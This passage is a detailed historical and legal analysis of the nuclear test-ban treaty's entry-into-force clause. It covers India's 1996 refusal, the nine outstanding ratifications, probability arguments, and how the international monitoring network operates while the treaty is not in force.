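In March 1996 India was still telling the Conference that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security. The governing Congress party then lost a general election, and the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a right-wing party that wanted India free to deploy nuclear weapons, formed a government that lasted less than two weeks. According to later reports cited by Johnson, its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, immediately authorised nuclear tests but lost power before they could take place. A minority coalition, the United Front, took office on 1 June. Four days later it said that it would keep India's nuclear option, meaning the ability to build weapons without a declared decision to do so.

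Ghose announced India's refusal on 20 June. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996) shows that Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, chaired the meeting. Ghose said India could not subscribe to the treaty "in its present form" because it was not a step towards universal disarmament. She then gave a reason that India had not used before. She said that countries around India, meaning China and Pakistan, were continuing their weapon programmes, and that India could not accept "any restraints on its capability" while others refused to give up their weapons. She also rejected any wording that would affect India's "sovereign right to decide" whether to join.

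That last warning was about the draft of 28 May, which made entry into force depend on the states due to host certain monitoring stations, including India. On 26 June India wrote to the president of the Conference and insisted that the draft drop all mention of monitoring facilities in India. As Mistry points out, this offered a solution for all sides. Without its stations, India would no longer have been on the list, and the treaty could have entered into force without it.

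At that evening's meeting on entry into force, Weston, the British ambassador, reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony and that nobody could bully it. Several diplomats who were there later blamed Weston for the final breakdown with India, though many people already believed India had made up its mind.

Two days later Ramaker replaced the list of host states with the list of 44. India could have left the first list by withdrawing its stations, but it could not leave the second, because it had reactors and the date that fixed Conference membership, 18 June, had already passed. In July Ghose said that if any countries insisted on including India in the list, they "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

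### India's case against the clause

India mainly objected that Article XIV took away its free consent. According to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996), Ghose told the Conference on 20 August that this was unprecedented in international law. Ten days later Shah spoke of "implied coercion". When a reporter asked what he meant, he said that every country had the right to decide whether to sign, but this text would not become a treaty unless 44 countries, including India, signed it.

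India invoked an existing rule, Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Article XIV is consistent with this rule, because India remained free to refuse and the treaty would not bind it if it did. Ramaker put this on record on 9 August, adding that it held whether or not the treaty's entry into force depended on the state in question. The clause gave India's consent more weight than a simple count of ratifications would have. Shah came close to conceding this at the same press conference when he complained that the negotiators had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

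India had a better argument about treaty practice. The partial test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had both required ratification by three particular powers, but those powers wanted the treaties and had agreed to the condition. Mistry notes that treaties include such provisions only when the states concerned agree to them. Ramaker's text listed India eight days after it had refused to join. The clause also put political pressure on India, because other governments could blame it for every year of delay. Weston intended this pressure. Such pressure does not make consent invalid, but India was right that some governments meant to apply it.

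India also feared that the "measures" in paragraph 2 of Article XIV might include sanctions. Egypt's statement in the committee's report supported Ramaker's assurance that the word did not refer to enforcement by the Security Council. On 8 August the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, wrote to India's external affairs minister, Inder Kumar Gujral, that Washington did not think the article allowed international sanctions against India. He offered to confirm this in a formal exchange of notes. Gujral replied that a bilateral assurance did not address a concern about a multilateral treaty. This was a fair objection to Christopher's offer, but it did not apply to Ramaker's assurance, which was addressed to all the negotiating states.

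No assurance could have removed the risk entirely, because the Security Council can act under the United Nations Charter without relying on Article XIV. India had reason to take sanctions seriously. In December 1995 the *New York Times* reported that India was preparing a nuclear test, and Mistry believes the threat of sanctions helped deter it. But that threat was about testing, and the clause did not make it any easier to punish India for staying out of the treaty.

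India's third complaint, that China had won a late change to the treaty while India had won none, was accurate. On 26 July President Clinton promised to support the June text "without change", and an American speaker repeated the pledge to the Conference on Disarmament a few days later. On 9 August Ramaker proposed the change China wanted, which raised the votes needed to approve an inspection from 26 to 30. In his reply to Christopher, Gujral objected that nobody had considered changing Article XIV to meet India's concerns.

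The two requests were not equivalent, however. China had already given up its demand to allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, and American officials thought its signature might depend on the inspection rule. India was not offering to sign. But the change for China weakened the American case for leaving Article XIV alone, because negotiators had reopened the text without losing the treaty.

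### The offer of 8 August

Christopher wrote his letter on the same day that Ghose made India's last proposal on entry into force. She suggested using the Chemical Weapons Convention's formula, under which the treaty would enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it. India appears to have dropped the ten-year condition in this offer, but it threatened to block the text if the clause still included India. Shah said later that the change would have let even this flawed text become a treaty in due course.

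He was probably right. Fifty-four states had ratified the treaty by April 2000, so the ban would probably have taken effect early this century under India's formula. The formula suited India, which would have stayed outside the ban and free to test without being blamed for delaying it. Britain and Pakistan found that unacceptable, but under the clause they insisted on, India still stayed outside the ban and free to test, and the treaty did not become binding on anyone else.

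According to Mistry, Shah told the General Assembly on 9 September that India would have let the treaty go forward if it had not contained the clause. Ghose had already made that offer the day before Ramaker proposed the change for China, so this was not just an easy claim to make after the event. Accepting the offer would have tested India's word, and a government that mainly wanted an early ban had little to lose by doing so, but Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan had other priorities.

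### Why India would not sign

On 20 August the American ambassador to the Conference, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the test ban only to keep its nuclear option open, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1996). ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, describes India's demands as unreasonable in its introduction to his recollections.

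Ledogar had been negotiating against India for two years, but Ghose's speech of 20 June supports part of what he said, because she stated openly that India would not accept restraints on its capability. Johnson also notes that India knew the five would never accept a disarmament timetable, and that it seemed unwilling to work with the other non-aligned states on a stronger preamble. Many delegations concluded that the timetable was a pretext.

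The demand for a disarmament timetable that Ghose took to Geneva was probably more than a tactic, because it had real support at home. Mistry cites a 1994 survey of the Indian elite in which 33% wanted India to have nuclear weapons openly. Another 57% wanted to keep the option without building an arsenal, and 58% of that group, about a third of everyone surveyed, would have given up the option if the nuclear-weapon states agreed to a disarmament timetable.

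India itself emphasised security as its explanation from June 1996. The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests* reported that both the government and the opposition objected to a treaty that would let China keep its nuclear weapons without guaranteeing India's security. China had exploded a device on 8 June, twelve days before Ghose's speech. But China's arsenal was not new, and Mistry thinks India's security had improved by the mid-1990s as its relations with China became more normal. India had also accepted the partial test ban in 1963, when the danger from China was much more immediate. Security may explain why India wanted to keep its nuclear option, but not why a government that supported the treaty in 1994 rejected it in 1996.

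Mistry himself attributes India's position to domestic politics. He compares five periods and finds that strong governments in New Delhi accepted limits on nuclear weapons, while weak ones resisted them. Nehru signed the partial ban in 1963, and a Congress government with a majority supported the talks in 1994. Indira Gandhi, still new and insecure in office, turned away from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and 1968. The United Front had no majority in 1996 and could not risk looking weak. By then, opposition to the test-ban treaty was popular in the press and in every major party. In a debate on 2 August, a speaker in the Lok Sabha (1996), the lower house of parliament, accused the United States of not wanting India to become strong.

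The pattern is suggestive, but it covers only five periods, and Mistry himself judged which governments were strong. His theory also doesn't easily explain why the Congress government demanded a disarmament timetable in January 1996, when it still had its majority. Mistry argues that no party could risk seeming soft with an election approaching. Outlook India reported the same worry at the time, and said the government had dropped a plan to send a team to Washington for disarmament talks. If Mistry is right, India might well have signed a treaty completed in 1994 or early 1995. But supporting a treaty was also easier then, when there was no final text to sign.

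Another possible motive was status. Indian politicians had long objected to a world divided into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not, which Vajpayee called "nuclear apartheid". If India had wanted only recognition as a nuclear power, it should have welcomed the British text of March 1996, which put it in the same category as the five. Some negotiators expected it to, but India complained of being singled out. Its objection makes more sense as a demand for equal rules, which would also explain why the concession to China caused such anger. Parts of the Indian press argued that the negotiators had reopened the text for China and ignored India because only China was a recognised nuclear power.

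The clause itself cannot be the main reason India refused to sign, because the refusal came first. Gujral also gave this order of events to parliament on 26 August, saying that the new Article XIV appeared only after India had declared that it would not accept the draft and had withdrawn its monitoring stations (Gujral, 1996, *Statement Re*). Being named may have hardened the decision, since the May draft had already made India's ratification necessary and Ghose objected to that in the same speech. But the demand that led to the refusal dated from January, when, Outlook India reported, policymakers in New Delhi were already coming to think that India need not sign.

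The clause does help to explain what India did next. Mistry found that the Indian press and politicians paid little attention to Ghose's security argument, but the charge that foreigners were trying to force India into a treaty produced the fiercest rhetoric of the debate. George Perkovich had predicted in early June that a make-or-break role for India would become an explosive issue there. After 28 June, an Indian government could no longer stay out of the treaty quietly. Gujral made three statements to parliament on the subject in July and August. He assured members that India would oppose any language that imposed an obligation on it "directly or indirectly, either today or at a later date".

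### Blocked in Geneva, adopted in New York

Ramaker issued his final text on 14 August. By then, RFE/RL reported, delegates were saying they could take the text to the General Assembly if India vetoed it. India used its veto at every opportunity over the following week.

In the committee, India opposed both the treaty text and a proposal to attach it to the committee's report. The report the committee adopted on 16 August therefore contained no treaty and recorded no consensus "either on the text or on the action proposed". The full Conference on Disarmament adopted this report on 20 August, at the meeting covered in its *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996).

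On 22 August Pakistan proposed sending the report to the General Assembly "for information". India objected to this too, with Iran's support. Gujral said a special report was unnecessary without an agreed text, since the Assembly would receive the report anyway as part of the Conference's annual report. Waiting for the annual report would have delayed the matter until the session that opened on 17 September, but the treaty's supporters wanted the Assembly to act in the session that ended the day before. In December 1995 the Assembly had asked for a treaty ready to sign by the start of the new session. Egypt then suggested that the president of the Conference send the report with a letter of his own, and India objected again.

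Near the end of the meeting, the Belgian ambassador, Baron Alain Guillaume, gave a speech thanking his colleagues, and in the middle of it he asked the Conference to issue the draft treaty as an official document on behalf of his government. Governments often make such requests for agreements negotiated elsewhere, but none had ever needed to make one for a treaty negotiated in the Conference itself. The president recorded the decision before anyone could object. It gave the text official status and a reference number, CD/1427, but did not amount to adoption.

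A few hours later in New York, Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, asked for a meeting of the General Assembly. Australia attached the Geneva document to its own draft resolution, so the Conference did not need to send it. "We regret that it had to be done this way," Butler said, according to IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996).

India argued that this broke the rules. Under the December 1995 resolution, Shah said, the Assembly could resume its session only to endorse a treaty that came from the Conference, and the Conference had not approved one. He also pointed out that one or two countries had used the same consensus rule to block a committee on nuclear disarmament that most members wanted, yet those members had not gone to the Assembly to get around the veto. After the vote, Ghose asked in the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996)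 how states could negotiate in good faith in Geneva if those unwilling to accept consensus could go to the Assembly instead.

Johnson defended the manoeuvre in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 8* (1996). She wrote that the members of the Conference made up only a third of the United Nations, and that when one or two states blocked agreement unreasonably or purely in their own interests, the wider membership should be able to decide. Objecting states would still be free not to join. This is a good answer to the charge that the Assembly was imposing a treaty on India, but it does not fully answer Ghose, because a government that expects others to bypass its veto has less reason to make concessions in Geneva. Russia and China supported the treaty but declined to sponsor the resolution because they did not want to endorse the procedure.

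India at first submitted amendments to the preamble, the scope of the ban and Article XIV, but they never came to a vote. They had no chance of passing, because Australia's resolution had 127 sponsors, more than two-thirds of the Assembly's members. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Another 19 countries did not vote, including some that had lost the right because they owed money to the United Nations. Iran, which had helped India block the report in Geneva, signed the treaty within a week of its opening for signature.

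### The veto that remained

India had two vetoes in 1996, from different sources. Its veto over adoption came from the Conference on Disarmament's rules of procedure. Those rules apply only to the Conference, so the treaty's supporters could bypass India by taking the text to a body with different rules. India also had to use that veto openly, objecting in meeting after meeting while other delegations appealed to it to stop.

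Moving to New York got the treaty past India's veto in the Conference, but not past its veto over entry into force, which is in the treaty itself. The Assembly adopted exactly the text that India had blocked. Ghose remarked that the Assembly had not adopted a Conference text, only one that was "identical" to it. In principle the Assembly could have adopted a different Article XIV, but the treaty's supporters treated the text as a package, and Russia had warned in Geneva that it would seek changes of its own if others reopened the draft.

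India can use this second veto by not signing and ratifying the treaty, without having to attend a meeting or raise an objection. After the vote, Ghose told the Assembly that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later". She added that the treaty would never enter into force as long as its text contained Article XIV.

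## Counting the cost: nine missing ratifications

Ghose's prediction has held for thirty years, but India is only part of the reason. If India signed and ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still be eight ratifications short. The number of Annex 2 states that had ratified peaked at 36 in February 2012, when Indonesia ratified, and fell back to 35 when Russia revoked its ratification.

### The United States, China and Russia

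President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, on 24 September 1996. He needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it, but on 13 October 1999 senators voted against it by 51 to 48. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), the debate was brief and highly partisan. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without test explosions, and that the monitoring network, then unfinished, would detect cheating. The association, which campaigns for the treaty, argues that experience has since answered both doubts.

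The Senate has not voted on the treaty again. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, he lacked the votes, Republicans gained six more Senate seats in 2010, and he turned to New START, an arms treaty with Russia. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. President Biden supported the treaty but did not push for a vote. On 31 October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a yearly United Nations resolution backing the treaty, explaining that it "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for others to ratify.

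China signed on the same day as the United States but, unlike Washington, says it is waiting for another country to ratify first. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reported in 2016 that China says it will ratify after the Americans do. *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, described this as very likely. The position fits China's aim in Geneva of equal standing among the five nuclear-weapon states. But the promise is easy to make and remains untested, since the Senate has never approved the treaty. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) still listed China with the United States and Russia among the nuclear-armed states refusing to ratify.

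Russia ratified the treaty on 30 June 2000, eight months after the US Senate rejected it. On 5 October 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced at a conference in Sochi that he meant to revoke the ratification, and Russia did so before the end of the year. It remains a signatory, which puts it in the same legal position as the United States.

The clause made that reversal easier. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to withdraw formally, with six months' notice. Because it was not, Russia could simply revoke its ratification. Such a clause therefore requires every listed country to be a ratifier at the same time, and the longer the early ratifiers wait, the more chances they have to change their minds.

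### Egypt, Israel, Iran and North Korea

Egypt, Israel and Iran all signed within three weeks of the treaty's opening. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported in 2010 that Egypt and Israel had both tied their approval to a comprehensive peace in the Middle East. In 2016 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said ratification depended on "the regional context and the appropriate timing". That year Israel co-sponsored a Security Council resolution urging the eight states then missing, including Israel itself, to ratify.

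Iran's stated objection resembles India's. It "considers that the Treaty does not meet nuclear disarmament criteria as originally intended", according to a statement the Center quotes, but the Center expected regional security to decide whether Iran ratified. The Observer Research Foundation also thought that none of the three would ratify until the region's rivalries eased.

The drawback of requiring 44 states to ratify is clearest with Egypt and Iran. Both had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states, yet either can keep the test ban from taking effect for every country by not ratifying it.

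In 1996 North Korea was also among the states whose Non-Proliferation Treaty obligations already ruled out testing, according to Johnson in UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*. Britain's list of eight would have left it out, but the list of 44 included it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and September 2017, the only ones by any country this century.

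So the crude formula included North Korea, a future tester that the more precise one would have missed. But including it did no good, because North Korea has never signed, and the clause gave it a veto over a ban on the nuclear tests it was about to conduct. The Center could not predict when, or even whether, North Korea would join, and suggested only that a peace treaty with the United States and South Korea might help.

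### India's offer of 1998 and what became of it

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, two months after Vajpayee and the BJP returned to power. Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. India declared a voluntary moratorium on further tests.

On 16 September 1998, Vajpayee told reporters in Madras that India would not sign the treaty as it stood, and that India's attitude did not depend on Pakistan's, according to Rediff's *PM rules out signing CTBT as it stands* (1998). Eight days later he repeated India's objection to being named in the clause in his address to the General Assembly, *Mr. Vajpayee's Statement, 53rd Session, 24th Sept 1998 at UNGA* (1998). He then said that India was discussing the treaty with "key interlocutors" and was prepared to bring those talks to a successful conclusion, so that entry into force would not be delayed beyond September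 1999, when the first conference on the missing ratifications was due. He added that he expected the other countries covered by Article XIV to join "without conditions".

The Arms Control Association's *India, Pakistan Commit to Sign CTB Treaty by September 1999* took this as a commitment to sign. Outlook India's *Striking A Bargain* was more cautious, calling the offer "cleverly nuanced" because it depended on the success of India's talks with the United States. The speech supports Outlook India's reading, since Vajpayee did not say that India would sign. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Statement by Prime Minister* (1998), he told parliament in December that six rounds of talks had narrowed the agenda to four issues, including the test ban, and that India was committed to turning its moratorium into a legal obligation.

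Even with its conditions, the offer was very different from "not now, nor later". Article XIV had not changed in those two years, but India had tested. Vajpayee said in the same speech that accepting the ban in 1996 "would have eroded our capability", but that India had now accepted the treaty's basic obligation by announcing a moratorium. This supports the suspicion of some diplomats in Geneva that India mainly wanted to keep its nuclear option. It also suggests that India could have tolerated the clause, despite resenting it, once it no longer needed to test.

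Nobody found out whether India would keep its offer. By the end of September 1999 only 23 of the 44 states had ratified, so India was one of 21 that had not and could not have held up the treaty alone. Two weeks later the Senate voted. The next day India issued a statement, the Embassy of India's *Press Release on India's position on nuclear issues/CTBT* (1999), which restated the offer but added that the Senate debate had shown the treaty was "not a simple uncomplicated issue". It said that the countries concerned, including India, had to build a national consensus first.

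The offer then became narrower. In a joint statement with Clinton in September 2000, Vajpayee said that India would keep its moratorium until the treaty took effect, subject to its supreme national interests, and would not block entry into force. Wagner (2000), in *India Reaffirms Its CTBT Policy, Pakistan Follows*, took this to mean that India would sign and ratify once the other 43 states had done so. A promise to go last, after states including Pakistan and North Korea, required very little of India. An American official told Wagner that India was no closer to signing than it had been in March and had done little to build the consensus it talked about.

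Since then India has kept the moratorium and has not joined the treaty. In 2009 a member of parliament asked whether the government planned to reconsider the treaty. The minister replied only that India remained committed to its moratorium and that the United States had not pressed it to sign in recent talks (Lok Sabha, *India's Stand on CTBT*, 2009). In 2021 the Permanent Mission of India told the Security Council that India had been unable to join because the treaty did not address several of its "core concerns".

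Part of India's old offer still stands. In October 2025 its ambassador recalled India's willingness to move towards "a de jure formalisation" of the moratorium, in the *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He did not say that India would do this through the test-ban treaty. A few weeks later India voted against a paragraph on the treaty in a resolution led by Japan, saying only that its views were "well known".

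In the same explanation, the Permanent Mission of India's *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), India declined to endorse a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons because such promises are "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", and said it preferred a treaty. India's promise not to test is also voluntary and reversible. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India at the United Nations, renewed that promise on 19 October 2026, according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026). India has not tested a nuclear weapon for 28 years, but no treaty obliges it to refrain from underground tests.

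### Pakistan's changing price

Pakistan says that it will sign once India does, but it has not always said this. On 23 September 1998, the day before Vajpayee's speech, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif told the General Assembly that Pakistan was prepared to join before the conference of September 1999. Outlook India reported that in return he wanted an end to the sanctions imposed after Pakistan's tests. CBS News reported that Pakistan's compliance would also depend on whether India resumed testing.

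These terms are looser than "India first" because they would have let Pakistan join ahead of India, as long as India did not test. Pakistan still did not sign. In September 2000 its foreign minister, Abdul Sattar, matched India's new pledge with a promise not to test before the treaty entered into force, unless an extraordinary event jeopardised Pakistan's security. By 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation again reported that Pakistan would sign after India. In 2016 Pakistan proposed that it and India agree not to test. The State Department welcomed the proposal but still considered the treaty the most practical way to make a legally binding commitment, according to The News' *US urges Pakistan, India to sign CTBT*.

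### Is waiting a reason or a cover?

If India and Pakistan both mean what they say, neither can join first, so the holdouts' conditions cannot all be met. Pakistan says it will sign after India. India pledged in 2000, as Wagner understood it, to join after the other 43 states, which include Pakistan.

A better reason to doubt that these states are waiting for each other is that Article XIV already protects a state from being bound before its rivals. If China, Egypt or Israel ratified this week, it would still owe nothing under Article I until the United States had ratified too. All three already have a signatory's duties, and ratifying would hardly add to them for now, so the risk of being bound alone cannot explain why they hold back.

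Other motives can explain why governments delay ratification. A government can use a ratification it has not yet given as a bargaining chip. Ratifying may also mean a fight at home over a treaty that will not take effect anyway. A government may want to wait until the last moment to see what its rivals are doing, and it may want to keep the option of testing. China's wish for equal treatment is probably sincere, and it has announced no tests since 1996, but waiting for the United States to ratify first also spares it from explaining a decision of its own. For Israel and Egypt, the lack of peace in the Middle East is both a real problem and a convenient reason not to ratify.

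Pakistan's case for waiting is stronger, because it has not signed. If it signed alone, it would be obliged not to test while India remained free to do so. Pakistan was apparently willing to accept that disadvantage in 1998 on the right terms. India could make the same argument about Pakistan, but Vajpayee ruled it out when he said that India's attitude did not depend on its neighbour.

Supporters of the treaty have often hoped that American ratification would lead the other holdouts to ratify. The Center reported that Manmohan Singh, then India's prime minister, had suggested in 2009 that it could prompt India to move toward ratification, but the Center saw no excuse for China or India to wait. If the United States ratified and China, India and Pakistan all followed, Russia, Egypt, Israel, Iran and North Korea would still be missing. Russia might well ratify again. A vote in the U.S. Senate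 would give the other four no particular reason to ratify, except perhaps Egypt, whose reliance on American aid the Center mentions.

### The odds of getting all 44

Suppose that each of the 44 states will ratify with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is then *p*⁴⁴. If each state is 95% likely to ratify, there is only about a 10% chance that all 44 will. If each is 99% likely, the chance is 64%. For an even chance that all 44 ratify, each state has to be about 98.4% likely to do so.

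Either shortening the list or allowing two absentees would have greatly improved these odds. With *p* at 95%, a list of eight states succeeds 66% of the time. A list of 44 that requires only 42 ratifications, or about 95% of the list, succeeds 62% of the time, so allowing two absentees helps nearly as much as removing 36 states.

The holdouts' own statements show that the assumption of independence is false. Suppose the United States and China each have a 95% chance of ratifying. If they decide separately, both ratify about 90% of the time. If China does whatever the United States does, both ratify 95% of the time, because there is only one decision. In the extreme case where all 44 states move together, they all ratify 95% of the time instead of 10%. So the simple formula is too pessimistic where states tend to follow one another, provided that the 95% is right for each of them.

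The states did not each have a 95% chance of ratifying. If they had, about two would be missing, and the chance of nine or more missing would be about 3 in 10,000. Of the eight listed states able to test in 1996, two have ratified, compared with 33 of the other 36. An average doesn't show this split, which lowers the odds that every state ratifies. If 36 states were certain to ratify and the other eight had a 72.5% chance each, the average would still be 95%, but all 44 would ratify only about 8% of the time.

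Naming a state can also change how likely it is to ratify. A government that knows the treaty cannot take effect without it can ask for more concessions, or may find, as India's did in 1996, that giving way has become politically impossible. The simple formula is therefore too optimistic, but one treaty is not enough to show by how much.

Counting rivalries is more useful to someone drafting a clause than counting states. The nine missing states present perhaps five separate problems: the United States with China, Russia, India with Pakistan, the three Middle Eastern states, and North Korea. If each problem independently had an 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all five would be about a third. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

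### The rejected formulas applied to the record

The negotiators rejected more than a dozen other conditions for entry into force. The table uses thirty years of ratifications to show how each would have worked. It assumes that every state would have ratified on the date it actually did, and adds the treaty's 180-day wait. For the two conference proposals, it shows how many states had ratified when a conference could first have met.

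| Condition | What the record shows | Would the treaty have entered into force? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: 30 ratifications | New Zealand was 30th, on 19 March 1999 | Yes, on 15 September 1999 |
| Australia, Indonesia: 60 ratifications | Chile was 60th, on 12 July 2000 | Yes, on 8 January 2001 |
| India's offer of August 1996: 65 ratifications | Gabon was 65th, on 20 September 2000 | Yes, on 19 March 2001 |
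| Ramaker's staged plan: 75 ratifications after five years | Uganda was 75th, on 14 March 2001 | Yes, on 23 March 2002, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference |
| Australia's second proposal: a waiver conference after two years | 21 states had ratified by 24 September 1998 | Possibly, if a majority of them had agreed |
| Austria: provisional application, two years after the first ratification | 21 states had ratified by 10 October 1998 | Provisionally, if they had agreed |
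| Sweden: 40 ratifications, including the five nuclear-weapon states | The total passed 40 on 15 July 1999, but the United States and China never ratified | No |
| United States: a waiver, if the five had ratified | The same two were missing | No |
| United States: 95% of a list, taken here as the 44 | 42 needed; 36 at the peak and 35 now | No |
| Iran: 65 of 68 listed states | Three could be missing; at least five always were | No |
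| Britain, March 1996: the eight states able to test | Two have ratified; there were three until Russia revoked | No |
| Ramaker's May draft: 37 states hosting stations | The United States and China were missing | No |
| Britain and France, Russia, China: all Conference members, all states with reactors, or both | The United States and China were missing, among others | No |
| India, January 1996: a commitment to disarm within ten years | The nuclear-weapon states never made one | No |

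Any of the thresholds based only on the number of ratifications would have brought the treaty into force quickly. These dates count Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Without Russia, the 60th ratification would have come on 7 September 2000 and the 65th on 5 October.

Any condition that required ratification by the United States or China would have failed. That includes Sweden's, which did not require India to ratify and which many delegations regarded as the sensible middle course. A rule requiring 95 per cent of the listed states to ratify would also have failed, because it allows for only two missing states and there have never been fewer than eight.

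By the five-year mark in Ramaker's staged plan, 81 states had ratified the treaty, six more than the plan required. Britain and Russia, which had opposed the plan but ratified the treaty by then, could have demanded a conference. But they would have needed more than a third of the votes there to stop the treaty.

### India's share of the blame

India's ratification would not have changed any result in the table. Wherever a condition failed, the United States and China had not ratified either, or the condition was India's own. India is therefore not directly responsible for the treaty's failure to enter into force. In August 1996 it also proposed a condition that would have brought the ban into force in March 2001.

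The governments that refused this offer have a worse record. Of Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan, only Britain has a ratification in place today. China has never ratified the treaty, Pakistan has never signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification.

India is still partly to blame. Its refusal gave Pakistan a reason to stay out, and its 1998 tests probably did not help the treaty win support elsewhere. Its promise not to block entry into force has never obliged it to do anything. The Observer Research Foundation argued in 2016 that supporters should amend Article XIV and accept that some countries would remain outside, which is close to what India proposed in 1996.

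The table cannot show how governments would have behaved under a different clause. Under Article XIV, governments risked little by ratifying early, because doing so did not yet bind anyone. If 60 ratifications had been enough to bring the treaty into force, Britain, France and Russia might have waited to see what India or China would do. Even if all three had waited, the dates in the table would have been only about ten weeks later, because nearly all the early ratifiers had no nuclear weapons. Simple numerical thresholds would have failed only if many of those states had also held back.

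A treaty in force might also have drawn in some of the holdouts. Johnson recalls that the Clinton administration won Senate approval for the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 partly by warning that the convention was about to take effect and that the United States would lose posts and influence by staying out. Under Japan's formula, the test ban would have been in force for four weeks when the Senate voted on it. That probably would not have moved many senators, because they worried mainly about the American arsenal, and a seat on a council in Vienna would not have addressed that concern.

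Entry into force also would not have bound the states that stayed out. In March 2001 the ban would have applied to Britain, France, Russia and dozens of countries without nuclear weapons, and the parties could have requested short-notice inspections on one another's territory. But every known nuclear explosion since the treaty opened for signature has been carried out by India, Pakistan or North Korea, which have not joined it. Even if the ban had taken effect in 1999, it would not have made any of those tests illegal.

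## Running the ban while the treaty is not in force

Although the test-ban treaty is not in force, 340 people in Vienna run a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. They work for the Preparatory Commission, which the signatories set up in November 1996 to get the verification system ready and to promote ratification. The commission publishes as the CTBTO, the initials of the permanent organisation that will replace it once the treaty takes effect.

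The signatories set up the Commission by a separate resolution, so it did not have to wait for the treaty to enter into force under Article XIV. Every signatory is a member, whether or not it has ratified. The United States and China therefore take part in its decisions, although they can only observe at the conferences on ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea are not members because they have not signed.

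### The monitoring network

The International Monitoring System is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, and hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans. Infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency waves in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations, or 91%, had met the Commission's technical standards by the end of 2025, and work had not begun on 13. The only new station to qualify that year is in China.

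A data centre in Vienna analyses the recordings and sends the results to signatories. The Commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.1 billion, and about 80% of that went to verification, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

The network had its first real trial on 9 October 2006, when North Korea exploded a nuclear device. Only about 60% of the system was in place. According to Johnson's account for UNIDIR, signatories had an automatic estimate of the time, location and magnitude within two hours. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, about 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear fission produces. This confirmed that the explosion was nuclear, which the seismic signals alone had not settled. The explosion's yield was below one kiloton, the size the negotiators had used as their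 baseline.

Twenty-two stations helped locate that test, and 189 helped locate North Korea's sixth, in September 2017. The area in which analysts placed the explosion shrank from 880 square kilometres to 109. The CTBTO attributes the larger number of stations partly to the growth of the network and partly to a much bigger explosion.

North Korea announced its tests, which made them easier to identify. A government that wanted to hide a test would keep it small. General John Shalikashvili's review for President Clinton concluded that the finished system would detect explosions of less than 500 tons anywhere in the world, and of 10 tons or less at Russia's Arctic test site. It might miss even smaller explosions.

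### The duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose

For the nuclear-weapon states, the main legal restraint on underground testing today is Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

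After thirty years, Britain or France could argue that the delay has released it from the duty that came with ratification. But their signatures arguably still bind them, because neither country has ever said it will not become a party to the treaty.

The United States and France are not parties to the Vienna Convention, although the United States accepts much of it as customary law. It therefore helps that all five nuclear-weapon states declared on 15 September 2016 that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the test-ban treaty's object and purpose. The Security Council recognised their declaration in a resolution that month, according to a joint statement by campaign groups in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

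The duty applies to 188 states, including six of the nine holdouts, but not to India, Pakistan or North Korea.

A signatory can escape the duty simply by making clear that it will not ratify. It does not have to give the notice or the reasons that withdrawal would require once the treaty was in force. In May 2002, the United States sent the UN Secretary-General a short letter saying that it would not ratify the founding statute of the International Criminal Court.

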